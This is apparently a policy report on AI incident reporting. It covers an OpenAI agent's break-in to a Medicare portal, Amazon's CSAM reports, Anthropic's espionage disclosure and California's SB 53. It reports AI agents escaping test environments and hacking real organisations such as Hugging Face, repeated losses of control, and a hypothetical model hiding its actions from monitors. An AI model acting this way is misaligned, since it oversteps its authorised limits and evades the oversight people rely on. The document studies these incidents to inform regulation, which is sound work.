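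That rating helps to explain why the AI Safety Institute, which tests and analyses new AI models, heard so late. On 19 September an adviser in Gallagher's office texted McDonald to ask whether the agency had involved the institute. McDonald replied that it had not, because it had first focused on checking the report, limiting the damage and searching for further intrusions. The adviser suggested contacting the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The staff were also worried about publicity. OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents, and McDonald planned to ask the company to agree not to publish anything about the Medicare portal without the government's consent.

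The agency's record suggests that this slowness was not new. In 2024 the national audit office, ANAO, judged Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only partly effective. A later audit looked at personal-data breaches that the agency had to report to the privacy regulator. Of 165 such breaches over seven years, the agency reported 117, or 71%, at least 50 days after it became aware of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI's 29 days compare well with this, though most of its critics in Canberra did not mention it. Many of the agency's recent breaches were of a different kind, in which impostors tricked customers into giving up their passwords, but the people affected also needed to know quickly.

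Several bodies in Australia could have done something with an earlier warning, though none could do everything.

| Recipient | When it heard | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | 10 September (found the email on the 11th) | Take the portal offline and repair it |
| Australian Signals Directorate | 15 September | Help to investigate, and question OpenAI's engineers |
| AI Safety Institute | 19 September | Analyse the model's behaviour |
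| National Cyber Security Coordinator | 19 September | Coordinate the response across government |
| Prime minister and cabinet | 19 September | Press OpenAI's leaders and propose new laws |

No one in the table could have penalised OpenAI for waiting, because notification was voluntary, as OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Expertise was also limited. The AI Safety Institute has received A$30 million over four years, or A$7.5 million a year, while its British counterpart gets about A$120 million a year, according to The Straits Times.

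### Early notice or verified notice

A company that checks a warning to be sure of it before reporting, as OpenAI did for a month, leaves the recipient exposed in the meantime, but reporting at once may lead the recipient to investigate something that never happened.

A simple comparison shows when each is better. Let $p$ be the probability that a suspected incident is real, $d$ the number of days the company would need to verify it, $H$ the expected harm for each day that the affected organisation doesn't know, and $C$ the cost to that organisation of investigating a false report. Early notice does more good than harm if

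$$p\,H\,d > (1-p)\,C$$

Suppose that verification takes 29 days, as it did here, and that a false report costs the recipient A$5,000 in staff time (an invented figure). If an AI tool has flagged a log entry and only one such flag in 100 is real, early notice is worthwhile only if a real break-in would be expected to do more than about A$17,000 of harm a day. If a person has read the log and is 90% sure that an agent broke in, the threshold falls to about A$19 a day. The company should therefore not report most raw flags, but should report almost immediately once a person has examined one and believes it is real. In OpenAI's review, humans already examine the material that AI flags, so the company could send a first notice at that stage.

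The comparison leaves out one advantage of waiting, which is that a company that verifies the facts first can tell officials how serious the incident is. If OpenAI had written on 12 August that its agent had entered a Medicare system and that it did not yet know what the agent had read, officials would have had to consider that the agent might have reached the medical histories of a country of 27.9 million people. They might have shut down services that patients needed, or the news might have leaked and frightened the public needlessly. By September, OpenAI could tell them that it had found no sign of access to patient records.

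Still, waiting a month helped less than it might seem. Services Australia could not rely on an outside report about its own server, so its staff spent two working days confirming the flaw and several more comparing their logs with OpenAI's account. They would have had to do much the same work if they had been told in August. They also had records that OpenAI lacked, so the two searches could have run at the same time. OpenAI's account of its agents' activity in Australia was still changing in October, so waiting for complete facts would have delayed the notice further.

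On 13 October K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could understand events as they happened. Two days later, Lehane promised that OpenAI would alert affected bodies in Singapore as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred (The Straits Times, *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*). He gave no deadline and said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

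Lehane's promise comes close to what Shanmugam asked for if "confident" means confident that something happened. If it means confident about what happened and how far it went, the promise would have allowed the delay in Australia. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, was a little more specific at the Australian inquiry, where he said his company would notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner".

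Lehane also pointed out that some governments want a company to finish a deep analysis before reporting to them, while others want to know as soon as the company does. He favoured letting each government choose its own deadline within a common international standard. These differences are a good reason to write each government's preference into law, since a company that operates in dozens of countries can't guess what each of them wants. But they do little to excuse the Australian delay, because OpenAI could have asked Canberra in August whether it wanted a preliminary report, and asking would have warned the government.

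### What the review recommended

Albanese ordered a rapid review in September, and on 10 November the government published its 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It did not publish the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. His own department ran the review with several other bodies, including Services Australia, the ASD and the AI Safety Institute, which were all involved in the case. Without the findings, nobody outside government can tell how critically these agencies assessed their own actions.

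Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), an article on a website that tracks AI incidents, quotes the most relevant recommendations. The third is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. The fourth is that it explore protections, modelled on Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules, for developers and others who promptly report incidents and near misses. Those rules restrict how the government may use information that organisations give its cyber agencies about an attack.

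The eighth recommendation suggests criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation and possibly a new offence of failure to prevent harm. A company would commit this offence if a model it had developed did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Burke said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Because the offence would depend on the company's precautions, prosecutors would not have to show that anyone there intended the break-in.

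Other recommendations would clarify how government agencies must report and escalate weaknesses and incidents, after Services Australia took four days to investigate the email and tell the ASD. They would also have agencies shut down or isolate systems that don't need an internet connection. The Medicare portal was an ageing system, and Gallagher has asked for its data to be moved to the government's main open-data site.

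Alongside the recommendations, Albanese announced an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to notify the government rapidly of cyber incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute. The Australian Computer Society, a body for technology workers that publishes Information Age, asked where the government would find people able to do this work.

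Ministers described the recommendations in firmer language than the text uses. Albanese told reporters that they "include mandatory AI company reporting", according to a Reuters story carried by The Standard, and CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* said companies would have to report immediately. The published text recommends only that officials consider such a duty. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it sets no rule or start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in parliament in 2027 but has not said how quickly companies would have to report.

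Walayat Hussain, an AI researcher at the Australian Catholic University, has proposed a 72-hour limit for sending such warnings. Had that limit applied in August, and had Services Australia responded at the same speed, the portal would have gone offline about 63 days after the break-in instead of 89. If the agency had instead acted on the September email within hours, the portal would have gone offline after about 83 days. Earlier detection by OpenAI would have made the largest difference. Had the company noticed the break-in within a week and still taken 29 days to send its warning, the portal would have gone offline after about 42 days.

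A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't make the company discover it sooner. OpenAI found this incident because it went looking, and Kwon agreed that it might otherwise never have come to light. Heavy penalties could give companies an incentive to notice less, as could a duty to report dangerous users. The protections in the fourth recommendation would weaken that incentive, unless the criminal offence in the eighth cancels them out.

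Orr told the inquiry that Anthropic had looked for similar break-ins on Australian government systems and found none, but the inquiry had no way to judge how thorough the search was. Hussain also proposed that companies keep logs of what their agents access and produce an audit trail on request, which a regulator could check.

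## Reports without the details needed to act: Amazon and Anthropic

A report can reach the right institution and still be useless if it leaves out the details needed to act. In 2025 Amazon sent more than a million reports of suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the nonprofit that collects such reports in the United States. Police could not act on any of them. That November, Anthropic published an account of an espionage campaign that had used its Claude models, and security researchers complained that it gave them nothing to search for. Amazon was reporting under a federal law, while Anthropic published voluntarily and had already given some recipients more information in private.

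### A million reports from one account

US law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they know about it. NCMEC adds any information it can find and makes the reports available to the police.

Amazon's reports came from preparing data to train AI models. Its software scanned billions of items from the public web and compared their hashes (digital fingerprints) with those of known abuse images. Amazon deliberately set a loose threshold, so the software also flagged files that merely resembled a known image. The company removed everything the software flagged and reported it through an account called Amazon AI Services.

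NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. Amazon submitted nearly three quarters of these, more than 1.1 million, which was about 5% of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds.

Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said that Amazon's reports contained almost nothing about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. "There's nothing then that can be done with those reports," she told Bloomberg, whose investigation appeared in The Star as *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026).

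Most of the reports were also wrong. In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) said its staff had since reviewed all 1,098,047 detections and confirmed only 4,376, or one in 251. It retracted the rest. NCMEC did not learn of the false positives until January 2026, when Bloomberg was about to publish.

The empty reports also misled the public. In July 2025 the New York Times reported a flood of AI-generated abuse images, based on 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year. Amazon had filed 380,000 of these, and none involved an AI-generated image. The press release for a Senate bill repeated the mistake. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn partly blames NCMEC's form, which had a single checkbox for "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for newly generated images, text requests and old photographs found in training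 data.

Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC's full figures for the year include more than 182,000 reports involving offenders who possessed AI-generated material, made it or tried to make it. These figures are less reassuring than the correction, which had comforted Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, who concluded that reports of such material were rare.

### What an investigator needs

A good report lets someone find a person or a place. *Testimony of Staca Shehan* (Shehan, 2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which NCMEC received images of an infant's abuse that appeared to be new. Data embedded in the files pointed its analysts to a possible address in Louisiana. Police identified the child and arrested the offender within five hours of the referral.

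For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed 66 people in technology companies, law enforcement and civil society about the tip line. According to their summary, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a usable report includes information about the offender and the victim, especially their location; the file or chat itself, since a hash alone is not enough; and the time of the incident, with an explanation of what that time refers to. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports contained neither the file nor the hash.

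| Detail | What it allows | Amazon's reports in 2025 | Amazon's reports by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file | Confirming what it shows and looking for clues to the child's identity | Missing | Included |
| Where the file was | Finding the right police force, or asking the host to remove it | Missing | Web address included |
| Who uploaded it | Identifying a suspect | Missing | The website's host may know |
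| Whether a company employee has viewed it | Opening the file without a warrant | Nobody had | An employee checks it first |

Nobody had uploaded these images to Amazon, so the company had no customer to name, and the most useful detail it could have supplied was the web address. With an address, NCMEC can ask the host to remove an image, and the police can ask the host who posted it. Removal took 2.6 days on average in 2025. Amazon was looking for copies of known images, so its reports were unlikely to reveal a new victim, but they could have shown where those images were still circulating.

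### Too many reports that look alike

Police officers told the Stanford researchers that they were overwhelmed by the number of reports, but the researchers concluded that the deeper problem was deciding which to investigate first. Two reports might each describe a man uploading one image, and an officer could not tell from them which investigation would lead to a child the man is still abusing and which would lead nowhere.

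Legal rules make the sorting harder. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file unless someone at the company has already viewed it, though other courts disagree. Companies often file reports automatically, or fail to record that an employee viewed the file. Attaching the files would therefore not have been enough to make Amazon's reports easy to use. Human review would have removed the false positives and let investigators open the remaining files without a warrant.

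Amazon says it used a separate reporting account so that these reports would not dilute its others. This probably limited the damage, because officers could set the whole batch aside. But doing so would also have set aside the 4,376 genuine reports, and only Amazon had the files needed to identify them. At an assumed 30 seconds per file, checking them all would take about 9,150 hours, or a year's work for six reviewers. Viewing such material is distressing, which is a good reason to automate the checks, but paying the reviewers would have been a small cost for a company of Amazon's size.

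### Meeting the duty without helping anyone

Amazon says it never had the missing details. It told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would not be actionable, because the data came from third parties (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*).

This is hard to accept in full. When Amazon reviewed the reports, it found web addresses for at least some of the confirmed images. McNulty said that other companies' AI-related reports, which were far fewer, did include details that NCMEC could pass on. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) says NCMEC told the Senate that an Amazon representative had described the systems as "intentionally designed not to collect or retain" information about the content or the user. If so, Amazon lacked the details largely because of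 how it built its software.

The law allowed this because, as Shehan told senators, it requires companies to submit a report but not to make it timely, substantive or consistent. A company can be fined for failing to report abuse material it knows about, but an empty report is enough to comply. As a result, according to Grossman in The Star's *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline* (2024), companies report borderline content to be safe, and the police have to deal with it. Amazon did more than the law required, since the duty applies only to material a company actually knows about and nobody at Amazon had looked at these files.

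Congress could require particular details, but for training data it would also have to make companies record where each file came from. NCMEC can't easily issue guidance itself, because a court ruled in 2016 that it counts as part of the government. If it tells companies what to look for, their voluntary searches may become government searches that need a warrant. The Stanford researchers suggest that a different nonprofit publish the list of important fields.

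NCMEC also has little power over the companies, and Amazon helps fund it and has a seat on its board. Persuasion has sometimes worked, as it did with xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot. More than 90% of xAI's reports were at first unusable. NCMEC met with xAI's staff without success and then appealed to X Corp., after which xAI resubmitted all its past reports with fuller information about users.

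Public embarrassment seems to have mattered more with Amazon. Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, opened an inquiry into eight companies in April 2026. By August, Amazon had people checking detections before reporting them and included web addresses and files in its reports, according to the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). The committee credits the inquiry, and NCMEC agrees that it helped. But NCMEC also noticed significant improvements in the early months of 2026, so Bloomberg's January story probably helped too.

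### What Anthropic told the public

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to try to break into the systems of about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Over ten days the company investigated, banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It published its report on 13 November, about two months after the discovery.

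The 13-page report describes the campaign stage by stage but contains no indicators of compromise. These are traces an intruder leaves behind, such as the internet addresses its machines used or the hashes of its files. With these, a hospital's security team could search its records and learn within hours whether the same intruder had been there. The team can't run that check from the report alone.

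Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report", according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Another specialist, known as djnn, said such reports usually provide web domains, file hashes, dates, tool names and advice on what to do. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* points out that a month earlier, the security firm Volexity had included indicators in a report on another group that used AI and had suspected links to China.

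Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, praised Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but asked for prompts, code samples and examples of where the AI had failed, so that defenders could learn how such attacks work and prepare for the next one.

### What Anthropic shared in private

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to give them to the general public. Beaumont's criticism is therefore right about the published report but not about everything Anthropic disclosed.

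Klein didn't explain in published comments why the public wasn't given these details, but there are plausible reasons. Attackers also read threat reports, and can replace an address once it is listed. SC Media noted that victims may need to finish their own investigations first, and that governments coordinate before they publicly blame another state. The prompts and code Easterly wanted could also help someone copy the attack.

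These reasons are stronger for prompts than for internet addresses. Anthropic had banned the group's accounts in September, so the attackers knew they had been caught and had weeks to change their equipment before November. Old addresses would still have helped a victim search its past records. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed lasting access to some systems to other teams, so an organisation unaware of a break-in might still have had intruders in its systems. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it may not have known every victim.

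It is unclear how much the indicators would have revealed. The group relied mostly on widely available tools that security testers also use, so a matching file might not have indicated an attack. Beaumont himself said defenders already had ways to detect the group's techniques.

Private sharing works well for organisations that have an agreement to receive the information. A small manufacturer without one depends on a government agency or a supplier to pass the warning on. Anthropic's report does not name the authorities the company told or describe what it gave them. Nearly two weeks after publication, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the company had "reportedly" notified those affected. Axios reported that Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, later told lawmakers that companies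 would need "good and quick and sensitive channels" for new information about AI threats. This suggests that existing channels were not good enough.

The public report was more useful to politicians than to security teams. It gave Congress a reason to question Anthropic, and the House committee's letter asked the company's chief executive to testify. But the report also drew suspicion because outsiders could check so little of it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a senator who had raised the alarm that people seeking "regulatory capture" were manipulating him, meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would hurt its competitors.

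In August 2026 Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told California legislators that the company had published its findings so that defenders could act, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Anthropic's 13-page report advised defenders to experiment with AI in their own defences, which is sensible but would not help anyone find an intruder. The same report would have satisfied a law that only required companies to publish an account of serious misuse. To help defenders, such a law would also have to require searchable indicators and name a body to pass them on to organisations outside the private agreements.

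## An emergency office receives the reports: California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Under the law, AI companies' reports of the most serious incidents go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Cal OES said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold.

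### Who must report, and what

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large.

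Computing power is a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a fixed threshold will miss new models that are just as powerful but took less computing to train. The state's technology department recommends changes to the threshold each year, but legislators have to adopt them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered company, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

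A developer has to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

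A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a cyberattack that a person directs falls outside the definition, however large.

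Only the fourth kind of incident can be reportable before anyone has been harmed. Late amendments narrowed certain categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law was a compromise after Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, still complained that SB 53 made developers prepare for "hypothetical risks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

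### From the incident to the annual report

The developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force, within 24 hours. The most urgent warnings may therefore go somewhere other than Cal OES. That makes sense if a neighbourhood needs evacuating, but it leaves the developer one day to work out which authority to contact.

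The reporting form must ask for four items, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal reference site:

1. the date of the incident
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
3. a short, plain description
4. whether it involved internal use of a model.

The list does not include the name of the model, the people or organisations affected, or whether the danger has passed. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Cal OES could therefore receive a compliant report and still not know whom to warn.

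Large developers also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. A company may use a model internally for months before the public hears about it. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer picks. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. The Reason Foundation fears that unless Cal OES analyses the summaries and shares what it learns, they will become a formality, with companies filing them even when nothing has changed.

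Incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The list leaves out private organisations, so it does not expressly permit Cal OES to send a report to a company whose systems an AI agent has entered.

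From January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity will be difficult because the law covers so few companies. If the report described one loss of control at a large developer, most readers could guess which developer, so Cal OES may have to leave out the details that would make the report useful.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The September 2025 amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. Violations include failing to file a report or making a false statement, but an incident is not in itself a violation. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

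### Why an emergency office

The law's reporting section gives no reason for choosing Cal OES, but the office had some advantages. It houses a threat assessment centre and the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), which has linked government and private companies on cyber threats since 2018. Its staff already deal with the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency. If an AI system shut down part of the power grid, Cal OES would coordinate the response even if another body had received the report.

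California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) is well suited to receive reports of a disaster that calls for ambulances or emergency power. It is less suited to receive warnings about a dangerous model, because the remedy usually lies inside the company. Cal OES can review a report, pass it on and include it in the annual summary. The reporting section does not authorize it to demand more information, inspect the developer's systems or order a test to stop.

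### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, mainly an internal research model, with reduced safeguards. Agents running on these models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to the tests.

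Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI announced its part in it on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Hugging Face had trouble investigating because safeguards stopped the leading commercial models from processing data about the attack. A researcher from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told California legislators on 10 August that the company had to use a Chinese open-weight model instead.

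At the same hearing, Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division of Cal OES, acknowledged that this and similar incidents had become known through voluntary public disclosure, not from any legal duty. He said OpenAI had not met the threshold. He did not go through the four categories, but comparing the incident with their definitions shows why he could reach that view.

| Reportable incident | The Hugging Face breach |
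|---|---|
| Access to model weights that causes injury or loss | Apparently not, since the agents reached only datasets |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An autonomous cyberattack, but far smaller than the law requires |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injuries |
| Deception of the developer that increases catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last row is arguable because the exception for tests that provoke deception may not apply to this test, which OpenAI designed to measure hacking. The answer would depend on whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI makes that judgment first because it decides whether to file a report. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told the hearing that he could not yet definitively classify the incident under the law. He spoke 20 days after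 the company's announcement, which is longer than the law allows for filing a report.

A 15-day deadline would have achieved little even if the breach had qualified. If the 15 days had started on 9 July, the first day of recorded activity, the report would have been due on 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly.

An earlier warning might have been more useful. Snow said OpenAI had detected similar misbehaviour by its agents in the weeks before the attack and had not fixed the problem in time. SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to report that either. Even if Cal OES had received a report in June, it could not have known that Hugging Face would be the target. The useful response would have been to make OpenAI suspend the tests until it fixed the problem, which Cal OES had no power to do.

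Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover other incidents either. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. Kyla Guru of Anthropic said one of the models involved was not a frontier model and suggested legislators consider whether the threshold was right. Meta also disclosed an incident, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

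A spokeswoman for Newsom told Mission Local that the state had designed SB 53 "to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law provides for updates through annual recommendations, but only the legislature can change the reporting threshold, and it had not done so by the time agents were breaking into companies.

### Who would read a report

Cal OES has had an online reporting portal for developers and the public since before the breach. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Snow whether any reports had arrived through it. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but gave no number. Bauer-Kahan said the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about serious cyberattacks. She thought the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would produce.

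Snow's office was still writing procedures for how the state could respond to an extreme AI incident and which agencies to involve, according to the transcript published by CalMatters. Cal-CSIC had also begun briefing developers on their duties under the law, more than ten months after Newsom signed it. AI reports compete with the centre's other work, which includes helping California's more than 1,300 water districts, some of them very small, protect themselves from hackers.

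The office does have expert help. In June 2026 the California Council on Science and Technology (2026), a nonprofit that advises the state, placed Michael Chen at Cal OES as its AI science adviser. Chen had worked at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, where he contributed to a catalogue of incidents in which agents went beyond what their operators intended. That work is very good preparation for reading incident reports. He reports to the commander of Cal-CSIC, but the council employs him, which gives him some independence from the agency. A second adviser, Justin Norman, works at the technology department on the law's definitions and thresholds.

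Chen's job covers incident reports, summaries of internal risk, cyber defence, response plans and coordination with other agencies and researchers. That is a lot for one adviser, though SB 53's narrow definition keeps the number of mandatory reports small. The Institute for Law & AI argues that Cal OES needs specialised expertise to review the incidents, and that the attorney general needs it to decide whether a company has broken the law.

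### A report with no clear remedy

The institute is most concerned about gaps in legal authority, which expertise would not fix. Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

Suppose a developer reports, accurately and within 15 days, that one of its models has been hiding its actions from the staff who monitor it. The developer has met its duty to report, so the attorney general can't penalise it for a late or false report. If it keeps using the model, Cal OES can't order it to stop. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the developer might face a penalty if it had broken its own, but developers write these frameworks themselves.

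Employees are a second source of information. Any employee who reasonably believes a developer has broken SB 53, for example by failing to report an incident, can tell the authorities, and the law forbids the company to retaliate. Those who work on critical safety risks can also report a catastrophic risk even if no one has broken a law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, give the employee who made the report monthly updates and inform the board every quarter.

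The Institute for Law & AI welcomes these protections but finds large gaps in them. SB 53 does not protect contractors, who often do red teaming for AI companies, or the outside firms that evaluate models. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue for damages. Warnings about catastrophic risk go to the attorney general or a federal authority, while incident reports go to Cal OES, so each office has only part of the information unless they share what they receive.

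The high threshold also limits employees. An OpenAI employee who noticed the agents misbehaving in June might not have been able to complain that the company had failed to file a required incident report. To be protected for reporting the risk itself, the employee would have needed good reason to believe that it could harm more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. It is hard to be confident of that when an agent has so far done nothing worse than leave its test environment.

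Supporters of the law reply that its first purpose is to generate evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma over when to act, because the information it produces can guide later laws. Under this approach, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Newsom convened after his 2024 veto.

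Some of the Carnegie report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. Chen, an author, now advises Cal OES; another author works at Anthropic; and an advisory group member works at OpenAI. These roles give them practical knowledge, but they are not disinterested judges of the law.

Their argument is a fair answer to the complaint about powers. Legislators who do not yet know which AI incidents are common or dangerous may reasonably want to find out before giving an office the power to stop a company's work. But the same argument makes the reporting threshold harder to defend. Catastrophes are rare, so a law that mainly collects reports of them will produce very little evidence. Near misses and small break-ins are more frequent, and the state can learn from them with much less harm done. The Hugging Face breach was among the most informative incidents of the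 year, and California learned of it only because the companies chose to publish. Singer and colleagues accept that the state will need to make sure it gets enough information on serious incidents.

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a fast-changing technology. A company that operates in all three may have to report the same incident to each state. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, but the reporting section has no such provision for another state's rule.

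### The attorney general turns to other laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the breach in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. Alabama's attorney general had already issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, rather than SB 53. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and endangered people by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards.

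The investigation produced information that SB 53 had not. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit, which suggests that the public had heard of only about a third of them. The incidents were not necessarily successful attacks.

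The complaint alleges that even under subpoena, OpenAI handed over "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, published its own technical report and an independent one, and notified the organisations affected. It also says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

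Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 against each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. More importantly, Bonta is asking for an order that would make OpenAI change how it develops and tests models. But a lawsuit is a slow way to get such an order. Bonta filed four months after the breach, and no trial has begun.

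### The proposal for an emergency shutdown

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including ways to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also asked how the state could require a "kill switch", which was part of the bill he vetoed in 2024. The Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations in consultation with Cal OES and four outside experts, and Newsom released them on 18 November.

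| | SB 53 now | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Incidents to report | Mostly those that have caused serious harm | A wider range |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees | Contractors and former employees as well |
| Independent testing | Not required | Licensed auditors, who give regulators unredacted findings |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | Emergency shutdown order |

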